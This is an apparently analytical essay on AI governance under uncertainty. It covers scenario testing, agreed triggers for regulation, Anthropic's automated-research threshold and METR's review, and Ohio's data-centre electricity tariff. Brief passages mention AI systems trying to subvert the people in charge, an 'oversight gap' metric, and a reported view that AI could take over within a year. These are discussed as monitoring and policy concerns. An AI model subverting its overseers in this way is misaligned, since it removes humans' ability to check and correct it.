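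Mengesha proposes testing strategies in hundreds of plausible futures, supported by a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file what they would do in each scenario. An authority would compare the plans and look for gaps before a crisis. The parties could do this without agreeing on how likely any scenario was. Mengesha does not report having run any of these tests.

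*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that simulation is one of the most underused tools in AI governance, since it can reveal a rule's unintended consequences before anyone adopts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that independent analysts stress-test the models of AI progress that influence investment and expectations.

The closest thing to a real test is in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which studies how much authority a single organisation should give an AI system. The paper simulates an AI that is getting worse, one that gives noisy evidence, one that is improving and one that is reliable. It compares a policy that adjusts the AI's authority as evidence comes in with simpler policies under the same conditions. The adjusting policy reduced the AI's authority when the evidence got worse and could restore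 it later, so the organisation did not permanently lose the benefit of a good system. This supports adaptive rules in general, but the simulated conditions were invented, and it is easier for a manager to take authority back from a system than for a legislature to repair a catastrophe.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a licensing law, a pause or a limit on computing power, but a modest one would be feasible. Combining the four models from the CSET workshop with fast or slow adoption and good or poor compliance would give 16 futures. Legislative staff could score each option in all 16 without a supercomputer, and Kalra and colleagues say the framework can also guide simpler evaluations.

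### Objections and replies

The choice of which futures to test can decide the result. Suppose A's allies add an extreme future to the invented example, in which AI does ten times as much harm and the options reduce it in the same proportions. Having no rule then costs 1,000, the rule costs 210 and preparing costs 262. The largest regret from preparing rises from 7 to 52, while the rule's stays at 10, so minimax regret now favours the rule. The added future changes the answer even though almost nobody expects it, because the method ignores probabilities.

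Adding an option can do the same. If someone proposes a ban that costs 60 in the slow future and 20 in the fast one, neither A nor B would choose it. But it becomes the best option in the fast future, which raises the regret there to 17 for preparing and 10 for the rule, so the rule wins again. Weighted totals had a similar weakness when a group set its scales by the options being considered.

In a discussion of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, an online post recommending these methods, the writer concedes that the choice of futures can be arbitrary and that wildly unrealistic worst cases would do harm. The writer replies that researchers have developed ways to find the relevant scenarios, though these still require judgement.

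A better safeguard is to report what a party would have to believe for the extreme future to change its choice. On expected cost, A would switch from preparing to the rule only if it moved about 6% of its probability from the slow future to the extreme one. B would have to move about 12%. The parties can then discuss whether anyone believes that, and an unlikely future can stay in the analysis without determining the result. Adding a ban that nobody wants also doesn't change the expected costs of the other policies.

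A second objection is that AI planners lack a tested model like the one water planners had. Engineers can check a river model against decades of measurements. The AI Futures Project has a detailed model of AI progress, but within three months AI was speeding up research more than was likely under even the model's most aggressive settings. Running a wrong model a thousand times could make people overconfident in a policy that fails.

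Lempert and colleagues reply that they use models to work out which consequences follow from which assumptions, not to predict. This can be useful even if nobody knows which assumptions are true. Analysts can also use many models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 models of the climate and economy from published parts, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their largest regret. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but does not assume that any model is more likely than another.

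This is only a partial answer for AI. The published climate models rest on a long record of temperatures and emissions, while the four CSET models have no comparable record. If all four leave out the same important process, testing a policy in each will not reveal the omission. The terrorism case is more encouraging, because the analysts had no reliable forecast of attacks and still found that the answer depended mostly on two factors. An analysis of an AI law might show that the answer depends on whether companies would comply. It might equally show that the answer depends entirely on the chance of a fast future. The parties would then be back at their original dispute, though they would know which probability would change the decision.

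People who expect catastrophe also object that a policy acceptable in every future may be too weak for the one they expect. Audits and whistleblower protection, which the opposed AI forecasters endorsed together, are like repairing leaks in a water system. Kalra and colleagues use leak repair as an example of a measure that is worthwhile in any climate, but it will not save a city from a severe drought. People who expect gradual progress can object instead that many cheap precautions add up to a burden.

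Robust policies can also be strict. In 2008 water managers in Copenhagen sized new drains for 70% more runoff than they had at the time, because making a drain bigger adds little to the price during construction but is very expensive afterwards. The analysis using 100 climate models pointed to faster emissions cuts. In the invented example, including the extreme future shifted the minimax regret choice towards the stricter option. Strong measures do well in these tests when acting late costs much more than acting early.

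Whether a choice can be reversed also matters. A town that forbids building on land that might flood can lift the ban if the land proves safe, but it can't easily move houses already built there. Similarly, a company that keeps a powerful model's weights private can publish them later, while one that has published them can't take them back. Kalra and colleagues conclude that a town should count the value of keeping its options open, not that it should always forbid the building. Critics of nonproliferation would add that keeping weights private also has drawbacks.

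The complaint is hardest to answer when a strong measure is expensive, slow to set up and useful in only one future. A verified international slowdown may be such a measure. Without agreeing to a slowdown, the United States and China could start early on the missing technology for checking compliance, which would be preparing and waiting on a larger scale. If AI advanced quickly before the technology was ready, the compromise would have failed the people who had warned about fast progress.

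## Agreeing in advance on what will trigger action

In the invented example, preparing and waiting suited both parties only because the legislature always noticed a fast future in time and then brought in the rule. The parties can make that response more dependable by agreeing beforehand on a trigger that will bring in the rule.

Both parties can accept such a promise because they disagree about how likely the fast future is. The rule costs 10 once it is in force. Party B, who gives the fast future a 5% chance, expects the promise to cost 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, on top of the 2 for preparations. Party A, who gives it a 30% chance, expects the promise to prevent 0.30 × 75 = 22.5 of harm.

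### Bets on the future

Negotiation theorists call this kind of agreement a contingent contract, because its terms depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the owner of a small company expects sales to double within three years, and a buyer expects them to stay flat. They could agree that the buyer pays 10 million now and another 5 million if sales double. The owner expects to collect the extra money and the buyer doesn't expect to pay it, so neither has to persuade the other. Some electricity tariffs use a similar idea, making a data centre pay for a minimum amount of power so that the developer bears the cost of an inflated forecast.

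Max Bazerman and James Gillespie, who recommended these contracts in the Harvard Business Review in 1999, pointed out that they also expose bluffing. An owner who predicts that sales will double but won't let the price depend on it probably doesn't believe the prediction. A mediator could use a proposed trigger in the same way. A legislator who is sure the fast future will never come has little reason to refuse a rule that applies only if it does. One who still refuses may really be objecting to the rule itself, or to the risk that the trigger will go off by mistake.

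Business contracts are usually settled with money after the event. Nobody could compensate A after a catastrophe, so an AI trigger must prompt action before the harm occurs. Flood engineers likewise must finish a barrier before the water rises.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from tidal surges since 1982. Its engineers knew that the sea would eventually rise too high for it, but not when. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the whole estuary up to 2100. The planners' main estimate was a sea level rise of about 90 centimetres, but they also tested an extreme case in which peak water levels rose by 2.7 metres.

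The plan keeps several options open for London, including raising the existing walls, storing flood water on low-lying land, adapting the Barrier to hold back higher tides, building a new barrier downstream and, at the extreme, closing off the estuary with a permanent barrage and locks. Each option works up to a certain water level, its threshold. To set the deadline for deciding on the next option, the planners estimate when the river will reach that level and subtract the years needed to design and build it. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadline comes sooner, and if it rises more slowly, London can put off the expense.

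The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the height of surges, river flow, the condition of the walls, building on the flood plain and how often the Thames Barrier closes. Engineers want to keep closures to about 50 a year, because frequent use wears the machinery and leaves less time for maintenance. In the winter of 2013–14 the Barrier closed 50 times, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. The agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

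The first full review led to an updated plan in 2023. Sea level rise was accelerating, so the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also called for a decision by 2040 on what will replace or supplement the Barrier, so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

The monitoring has therefore succeeded at least once, by bringing expensive work forward. No government has yet had to pay for a new barrier, which would be a larger test. The Thames is also an unusually favourable case, because the sea rises by millimetres a year, anyone can read a tide gauge, and hardly anyone benefits from a wrong reading.

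### What a trigger needs

The parties have to accept the indicator before they know what it will show. They need to agree on who measures it, what level triggers action and how long it must stay at that level. Nobody had agreed on such details in the Keystone XL dispute, so people argued over what the fall in the oil price meant. At the CSET workshop, each camp could explain away evidence against its view. An agreed trigger is one answer to that problem too, because the parties decide how to interpret the evidence before they see it.

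Both sides also need to see the data, or to trust someone who does. The warning has to come early enough to leave time to act, including time to pass a law, hire inspectors and write technical standards. Preparation helps mainly by shortening the time these steps take after the warning.

Finally, the agreement has to bind somebody to act. American law extends unemployment benefits in a state when its unemployment rate passes set levels, without another vote in Congress. A licensing law could work the same way, taking effect when an agency certifies that the trigger condition has been met. If the legislature only promises to consider a rule, opponents can block it later, and A has given up an immediate rule in return for very little.

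### How reliable the trigger has to be

Suppose the legislature notices a fast future only half the time. When it does, the total cost is 37, as before. When it doesn't, the harm is 100 and the preparations have cost 2, so the total is 102. The average cost in the fast future is 69.5. For A, preparing and waiting now costs 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 69.5 = 22.25, which is worse than the 16 for bringing in the rule now. For B, it costs 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 69.5 = 5.375, which is worse than the 5 for having no rule. The parties return to their original positions and are deadlocked again.

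| Chance of noticing a fast future | A: prepare and wait | A: rule now | B: prepare and wait | B: no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 16 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 75% | 17.4 | 16 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 22.25 | 16 | 5.375 | 5 |

If d is the chance of noticing the warning, the expected loss from preparing is 32 − 19.5d for A and 7 − 3.25d for B. Preparing is better than A's alternative when d is above about 82%, and better than B's when d is above about 62%. A needs a more reliable trigger because it could have had a rule from the start, and a missed warning would leave it without one. B would otherwise have no rule, so even an unreliable warning adds some protection.

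False alarms matter more to B. If the trigger goes off in the slow future, the legislature brings in an unnecessary rule at a cost of 10. Even if the trigger caught every fast future, B would prefer no rule if the chance of a false alarm in the slow future were above about 13%, while A would accept a chance of up to 50%. A lower threshold catches more fast futures but also gives more false alarms, so the parties will want different thresholds. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of fast futures and goes off in 10% of slow ones. Preparing then costs A 15.15, less than the 16 of A's alternative, but it costs B 5.025, slightly more than the 5 B expects with no rule. For both to gain, the trigger would have to be slightly more accurate or the preparations slightly cheaper.

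### If-then commitments

AI companies already have policies with a similar structure. Holden Karnofsky of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called them if-then commitments in 2024. The company commits to put specific protections in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delay development or release if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to stop the public from using it for that purpose. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds.

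People with opposed forecasts can support this arrangement because a company whose models never gain the ability never has to pay for the protections. But the company writes the condition and the response, measures its own models and decides whether it has met the condition, so the arrangement is not a contingent contract between opponents. In November 2026, it got its first serious test on the question that divides the fast-progress and gradual-progress views.

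### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" that its AI systems will improve as much in one year as they would otherwise have improved in two. AI, rather than added staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

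The evidence for such judgements had been weak earlier in the year. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about how much its models helped with research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because its sample was small and its questions were imprecise, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

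Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

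METR then investigated the pace of progress. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

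The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup, but thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

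In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check that evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

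Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the risk to investors. In its filing of 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

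Some readers thought Anthropic should have gone further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's public findings that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She estimated that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, that would take four to nine times as much work with the same computing power. The tenfold figure also allows for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra's estimate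 depends heavily on a simple model of research, and she calls it very uncertain.

Someone who expects gradual progress could accept METR's figures and still reject what Cotra expects to follow. In September, discussing an earlier chart of Anthropic's research, Narayanan had already argued that automating tasks is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He cited programming as a precedent. When AI began to write nearly all the code at some companies, they still needed engineers, and their products did not clearly become much better for users. METR's evidence on pace is harder to dismiss than a chart of automated tasks, but it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

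Crossing the threshold had modest consequences. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, test its models' alignment more systematically and publish its findings. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The 2023 version of the policy required the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

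The company does sometimes accept delays for safety. It postponed training a new model by more than a month to improve safeguards against model theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). But for people who fear rapid AI progress, the November declaration led to better monitoring and no binding slowdown. It placed no burden on people who doubt that progress will be rapid, and gave them no reason to change their minds.

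### Indicators that outsiders could use

A trigger that binds several companies needs measurements they all report in the same way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics for this. Some track how much of the research AI does, through the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital instead of people. Others cover results, such as whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research.

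They also propose tracking the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more code and experiments than anyone can review. The metrics include how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, how many AI errors get past human reviewers and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge. Opposed parties could agree on such measures, since someone who doubts that AI research will ever run away can still accept that a company should do more checking if errors are getting through.

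No metric is enough on its own. A fall in the number of researchers might mean that AI has replaced them or that the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, and would be particularly concerned if AI made more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. Companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals.

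In another proposal, from November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss progress made at that stage.

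Narayanan's preferred target for regulation, a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, would be the easiest trigger for both sides to accept. It would also be one of the hardest to detect early, and the parties would have to define it. Lorica (2026) asks in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, a question that METR's findings make more pressing. A company in which AI does 80% of the research might look like a closed loop to A and an ordinary productivity gain to B.

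### How triggers can fail

If a costly rule applies above a certain score, a company has a reason to stay below it, or to appear to. It could keep a trigger based on public models from going off by delaying its releases. Mowshowitz observes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Tests may also fail to keep up with progress on well-specified tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

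Defenders of triggers can reply that a company would struggle to fake many indicators at once, especially spending and staff numbers, which its auditors already examine. The trigger could also go off if a company fails to provide the data. That would remove the benefit of hiding it, but would also punish a company that had only been careless.

The party that holds the data has great influence over the result. Anthropic decided when it had met its threshold, and it removed the forecasts for its future models, among other things, from METR's assessment. Because it based its decision on such expectations, readers can't judge whether it decided too early or too late. Anthropic also had little reason to hide that it had met the threshold, because declaring this led to no burdensome obligation. A company that would have to stop training once it met its threshold might judge a factor of 1.97 differently.

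Outside access has nevertheless improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an earlier part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions. In November METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report. A regulator with legal access to the data could decide whether the trigger had been met without revealing secrets to competitors, but both sides would have to trust the regulator.

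Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Some changes are improvements, and METR's criticism of the February report was a good reason to pay more attention to acceleration short of full automation. The Environment Agency also changed its deadlines, but it did so after a review on a known schedule, using indicators it had named years earlier. An AI agreement could likewise allow changes only at fixed reviews and with both sides' consent, and delay their effect so that nobody could raise a threshold just before crossing it.

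Fast progress may leave too little time to agree on triggers and act on them. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show a faster trend only after the research behind it is over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. A rule that takes nine months to set up after the trigger might never take effect.

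Anthropic's threshold addresses this delay by counting progress that the company expects as well as progress it has seen. But this brings back the original problem, because a trigger based on a forecast works between opposed parties only if they both accept the forecaster, and B would not accept A's. The parties could instead attach less burdensome actions, such as inspections and mandatory reporting, to early, uncertain signs, and save the more burdensome ones for measured results. They could also name a forecasting panel in advance and agree to use its median forecast, whatever it turned out to be.

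If the warning would still come too late, the parties can reverse the arrangement, so that the rule takes effect now and they lift it if agreed results appear. B opposed the permanent rule because it would mean a loss of 10 in the slow future. If the rule ended early enough to keep that loss below about 3.7, and stayed in place in the fast future, B would expect to do better with it than with no rule, and A would prefer it to a permanent one. Evidence that would justify lifting the rule is hard to find, because a slow year might mean that AI is a normal technology or only that the jump has not started yet. A would want to know which before giving up the rule.

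## Forecasts of data-centre electricity demand

Electricity planners already have to act on a disputed forecast about AI. A utility that waits to see how much power data centres need may build its lines too late, while building for every proposed data centre may leave its other customers paying for lines nobody uses. In 2025 regulators in Ohio responded by making data-centre developers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it.

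### How a utility forecasts demand

The simplest way to forecast *load*, the demand on a utility's network, is to extend the past trend. An econometric forecast estimates how demand has responded to incomes and prices, and an end-use forecast adds up what each kind of appliance or machine will consume. These methods work best when demand comes from millions of homes and businesses whose habits change slowly.

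A single data centre can use as much power as a city. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, told the regional grid operator PJM in September 2025 that data centres had made growth in electricity demand more concentrated, less connected to the wider economy and harder to predict with traditional models. According to AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), it therefore adds a large project to its forecast only if the customer has signed an agreement, and takes the timing of the new demand from the contract. It also checks these additions against its economic forecast to avoid counting the same growth twice.

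Forecasts vary widely for several reasons. A developer can ask several utilities to supply one data centre, and each may include the request in its forecast. Some developers ask for power before they have a tenant. More efficient chips could reduce demand, or could increase it by making AI cheaper to use. Nobody knows how much AI people will pay to use. Expecting fast or gradual AI progress also doesn't directly imply a particular level of electricity demand, because better methods could make AI much more capable without using much more electricity, and a technology that spreads slowly can still need a lot of it.

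In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. The high estimate is nearly twice the low one, though the forecast looked only four years ahead. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency published scenarios for worldwide data-centre demand in 2035 that ranged from about 700 to about 1,700 terawatt-hours a year.

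If a forecast is too high, other customers pay more. Utilities recover the cost of a transmission line over several decades, so homes and shops cover a larger share if a data centre never opens or closes early. In the PJM region, their bills can rise even sooner, because the grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available, and a higher forecast tends to raise that price. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* describes this complaint. If a forecast is too low, new customers have to wait. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023 and did not resume for more than two years.

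### The energy forecasts of the 1970s

In the 1970s many forecasters predicted how much energy the United States would use in 2000. It used 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the range of forecasts that the Department of Energy had collected. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, found that almost every forecaster had considered such a low figure implausible. They had not foreseen how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil embargoes. The exception was the energy analyst Amory Lovins, whose scenario the department left out of its collection.

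In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast of sustained growth in electricity demand to help sell nuclear plants. Utilities subsidised early orders. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in demand dropped to a few percent a year. Nuclear plants did not become cheaper as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

This doesn't show that today's forecasts are too high. Forecasters in the 1970s looked decades ahead at a whole economy, while a utility in 2026 can point to signed contracts for particular sites. But data centres could also become more efficient than planners expect, and an American utility has a reason to forecast growth because it earns a regulated return on what it builds. Craig and colleagues add that a forecast can fail because people act to avoid what it predicts. Climate policy, for example, helped to make the RCP8.5 scenario implausible.

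### Two rival settlements in Ohio

In May 2024 AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a separate tariff, or set of charges and conditions, for data centres. More than 50 customers had asked for over 30,000 megawatts at about 90 sites, while the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers had been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts in recent years. The arguments appear in the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) submitted to Florida regulators in another case.

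AEP Ohio held seven meetings open to all the parties, who then split into two groups. Amazon's data-centre company, Microsoft, Google, a manufacturers' group and several energy suppliers filed a settlement on 10 October 2024. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and others filed a different one on 23 October (PUCO, 2025).

| Term | Technology companies and manufacturers | AEP Ohio and the consumer advocate |
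|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New loads above 50 megawatts in any industry, if AEP Ohio proves that the network lacks capacity | New data centres above 25 megawatts |
| Share of reserved capacity that the largest customers always pay for | 75% to 85%, lowest for the longest contracts | 85% |
| Contract length after a start-up period of up to four years | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Leaving early | After year 5, 7 or 9, with a one-year fee on the shortest contract only | After five years beyond the start-up period, with a three-year fee |
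| Capacity a customer can pass to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |

The two sides also had different estimates of what the network would need. AEP Ohio's engineers calculated that central Ohio might need one large new line if demand reached 11,500 megawatts, and three if it reached 14,500. Kevin Higgins, a witness for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, assumed one line with a present-value cost of $1.2 billion. He calculated that data centres would bring in about $2.1 billion if they reserved 6,407 megawatts for eight years and paid for at least 60% of it. On that estimate, the weaker terms would easily protect other customers.

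AEP Ohio objected that Higgins had considered only one line and assumed constant transmission rates. Higgins accepted that three lines would change his result. If each line cost the same, three would cost $3.6 billion, well above the revenue he expected. By the same rough arithmetic, an 85% minimum would bring in about $3.0 billion over the eight years, which would pay for two lines but not three. The number of lines therefore affected the result more than the difference between the two settlements' minimum charges.

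The commission found that both groups had bargained seriously and that no party could veto a settlement. On 9 July 2025 it adopted AEP Ohio's version by five votes to none, according to the minutes (PUCO, 2025). In its order, quoted by EPRI, an electricity research organisation, the commission reasoned that data centres bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not.

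Utilities elsewhere have looked for similar protection. In Virginia, a subsidiary of Dominion Energy proposed a separate class for customers of at least 25 megawatts with steady demand, who would have to sign contracts of at least 14 years. Hearings on the proposal began in September 2025.

### What the tariff requires

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, which took effect on 23 July 2025, requires a data centre to reserve a fixed capacity and pay each month for a minimum share of it. The share rises with the capacity reserved. A customer that reserves 50 megawatts pays for at least 36.25, one that reserves 100 pays for at least 82.5, and any customer above about 117 pays for at least 85%. A customer that reserves 1,000 megawatts therefore pays for at least 850, as the public radio station WYSU (2025) explained. If a customer's actual use has been higher, the minimum is 85% of its peak in the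 previous 11 months.

The contract can last up to 12 years. During the start-up period, the reserved capacity grows in steps, from at least half of the full amount in the first year to at least 90% in the fourth. A customer can leave once five years have passed after this period, but must pay three more years of minimum charges. Leaving as early as possible therefore costs about as much as paying the minimum until the contract ends.

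AEP Ohio also requires security equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless the customer has a high credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount. Before signing, a developer must control the land and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study of the project's effect on the network. If the developer then cancels or delays by more than a year, it must reimburse the full cost of construction. It can pass some of its capacity to another data centre, but the two may not exchange money beyond the cost of the transfer, so nobody can reserve capacity to resell at a profit.

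These charges pay for the network but not for power plants, because customers in Ohio can choose their own electricity supplier. A data centre could still return to AEP Ohio's default supply and raise prices for everyone else who used it. In August 2026 PUCO ordered the company to buy power separately for any data centre that returns, and to charge that data centre the entire cost.

### What happened to the requests

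Requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000 once customers had to pay for a study, and customers signed contracts for only 5,642. Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, reports that the company credits the tariff with separating real projects from "tire kickers". Including the 12,219 megawatts contracted before the tariff, AEP Ohio expected almost 18,000 megawatts of new demand by 2035.

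The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes this account. Its president said AEP had never used 30,000 megawatts as a planning forecast and had not reduced the forecast it gave to PJM (Evans, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). The association has a good point about the starting figure. In September 2025 AEP gave PJM a forecast of 11,100 megawatts, which was 85% of the 13,000 megawatts of projects whose developers had paid for a study. Applying the same 85% to the contracts that customers eventually signed gives about 4,800 megawatts.

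So even the forecast based on paying applicants was more than twice as high as the contracts justified. A study fee of at most $100,000 is small for a project that can cost a billion dollars, and developers became much more selective when they had to commit to years of payments.

The manufacturers said in February 2026 that AEP's forecast was still at least 3,300 megawatts too high. They argue that the company treats speculative requests as guaranteed demand (Energy Central, *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*). The 85% figure can also mislead, because it is the share of reserved capacity a customer pays for, not the share it will use. A data centre that uses half its reserved capacity still pays for 85%, but the grid needs to supply only half.

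The fall in requests also does not show that all the missing projects were speculative. Some developers may have moved to places with easier terms, as one opponent had warned they could. Neither the commission's critics nor AEP Ohio had a way to count these projects.

In March 2026 SB Energy, a developer, announced a campus of about 10,000 megawatts at Piketon, in southern Ohio, and committed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission (AEP, 2026). In October AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84,000 megawatts, mainly because of this one site (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The site's planned load is nearly twice the total that customers had signed for under the tariff by February.

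Requiring commitments from customers doesn't always shrink a forecast. Utility Dive reported that AEP's large loads in Texas that complied with a new state law and had letters of agreement grew from 13,000 megawatts in the autumn of 2025 to 36,000 by the following February. These letters may bind customers less firmly than Ohio's contracts.

### What a signature reveals

Suppose a developer that signs a contract would gain 40 if its data centre went ahead and lose 60 in minimum charges if it didn't. If p is the chance that the project goes ahead, signing is worthwhile when 40p is greater than 60(1 − p), so p must be above 60%. When a request is free, a developer with a 1% chance still has a reason to make one. Planners can therefore infer from a signature, but not from a request, that the developer is fairly confident. If failure cost only 40, the threshold would fall to 50%, and a signature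 would be weaker evidence of confidence.

But confident developers can be wrong, even all at once. If demand for AI services collapsed, many data centres might fail at the same time, when nobody else wanted their capacity. The security covers only half of the minimum charges, and the financially strongest companies don't have to provide any. Higgins spread the cost of a new line over 40 years, whereas a contract lasts 12 at most. Other customers bear the risk after that, so the tariff only reduces the cost of a wrong forecast.

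The tariff also leaves the utility's own forecast untested. Developers lose money if they overstate their needs, but AEP risks no comparable loss on the figure it gives to PJM. This helps to explain why the manufacturers still call for an independent review. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (August 2025) also cites testimony from the association's expert that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers.

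Manufacturers and other large energy users challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that the commission had relied on speculation. The state's consumer advocate defended the tariff in a brief in March 2026 (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026). Although the two sides still disagree about how much power AI will need, the commission decided who would pay if the developers' forecasts proved too high, and AEP Ohio could start connecting data centres again.

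### Which planning methods the parties used

The tariff is a contingent agreement, because a developer's losses depend on whether its forecast comes true. The parties made little use of the other methods. They did no joint fact-finding, and each side relied on its own witnesses. At the hearing, a lawyer for the manufacturers asked AEP Ohio's engineer whether his model included a long list of power plants in the area. He could not answer without consulting the model, and the judge stopped the questions. In a joint fact-finding, the parties would have agreed on what to include before he ran the model.

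The commission asked whether each settlement was the product of serious bargaining, whether it benefited customers and the public, and whether it violated any important regulatory principle. Jobs, bills and reliability all came up in the arguments, but the commission did not score the settlements with weighted criteria, so a reader can't tell how much of one the commissioners would have given up for another.

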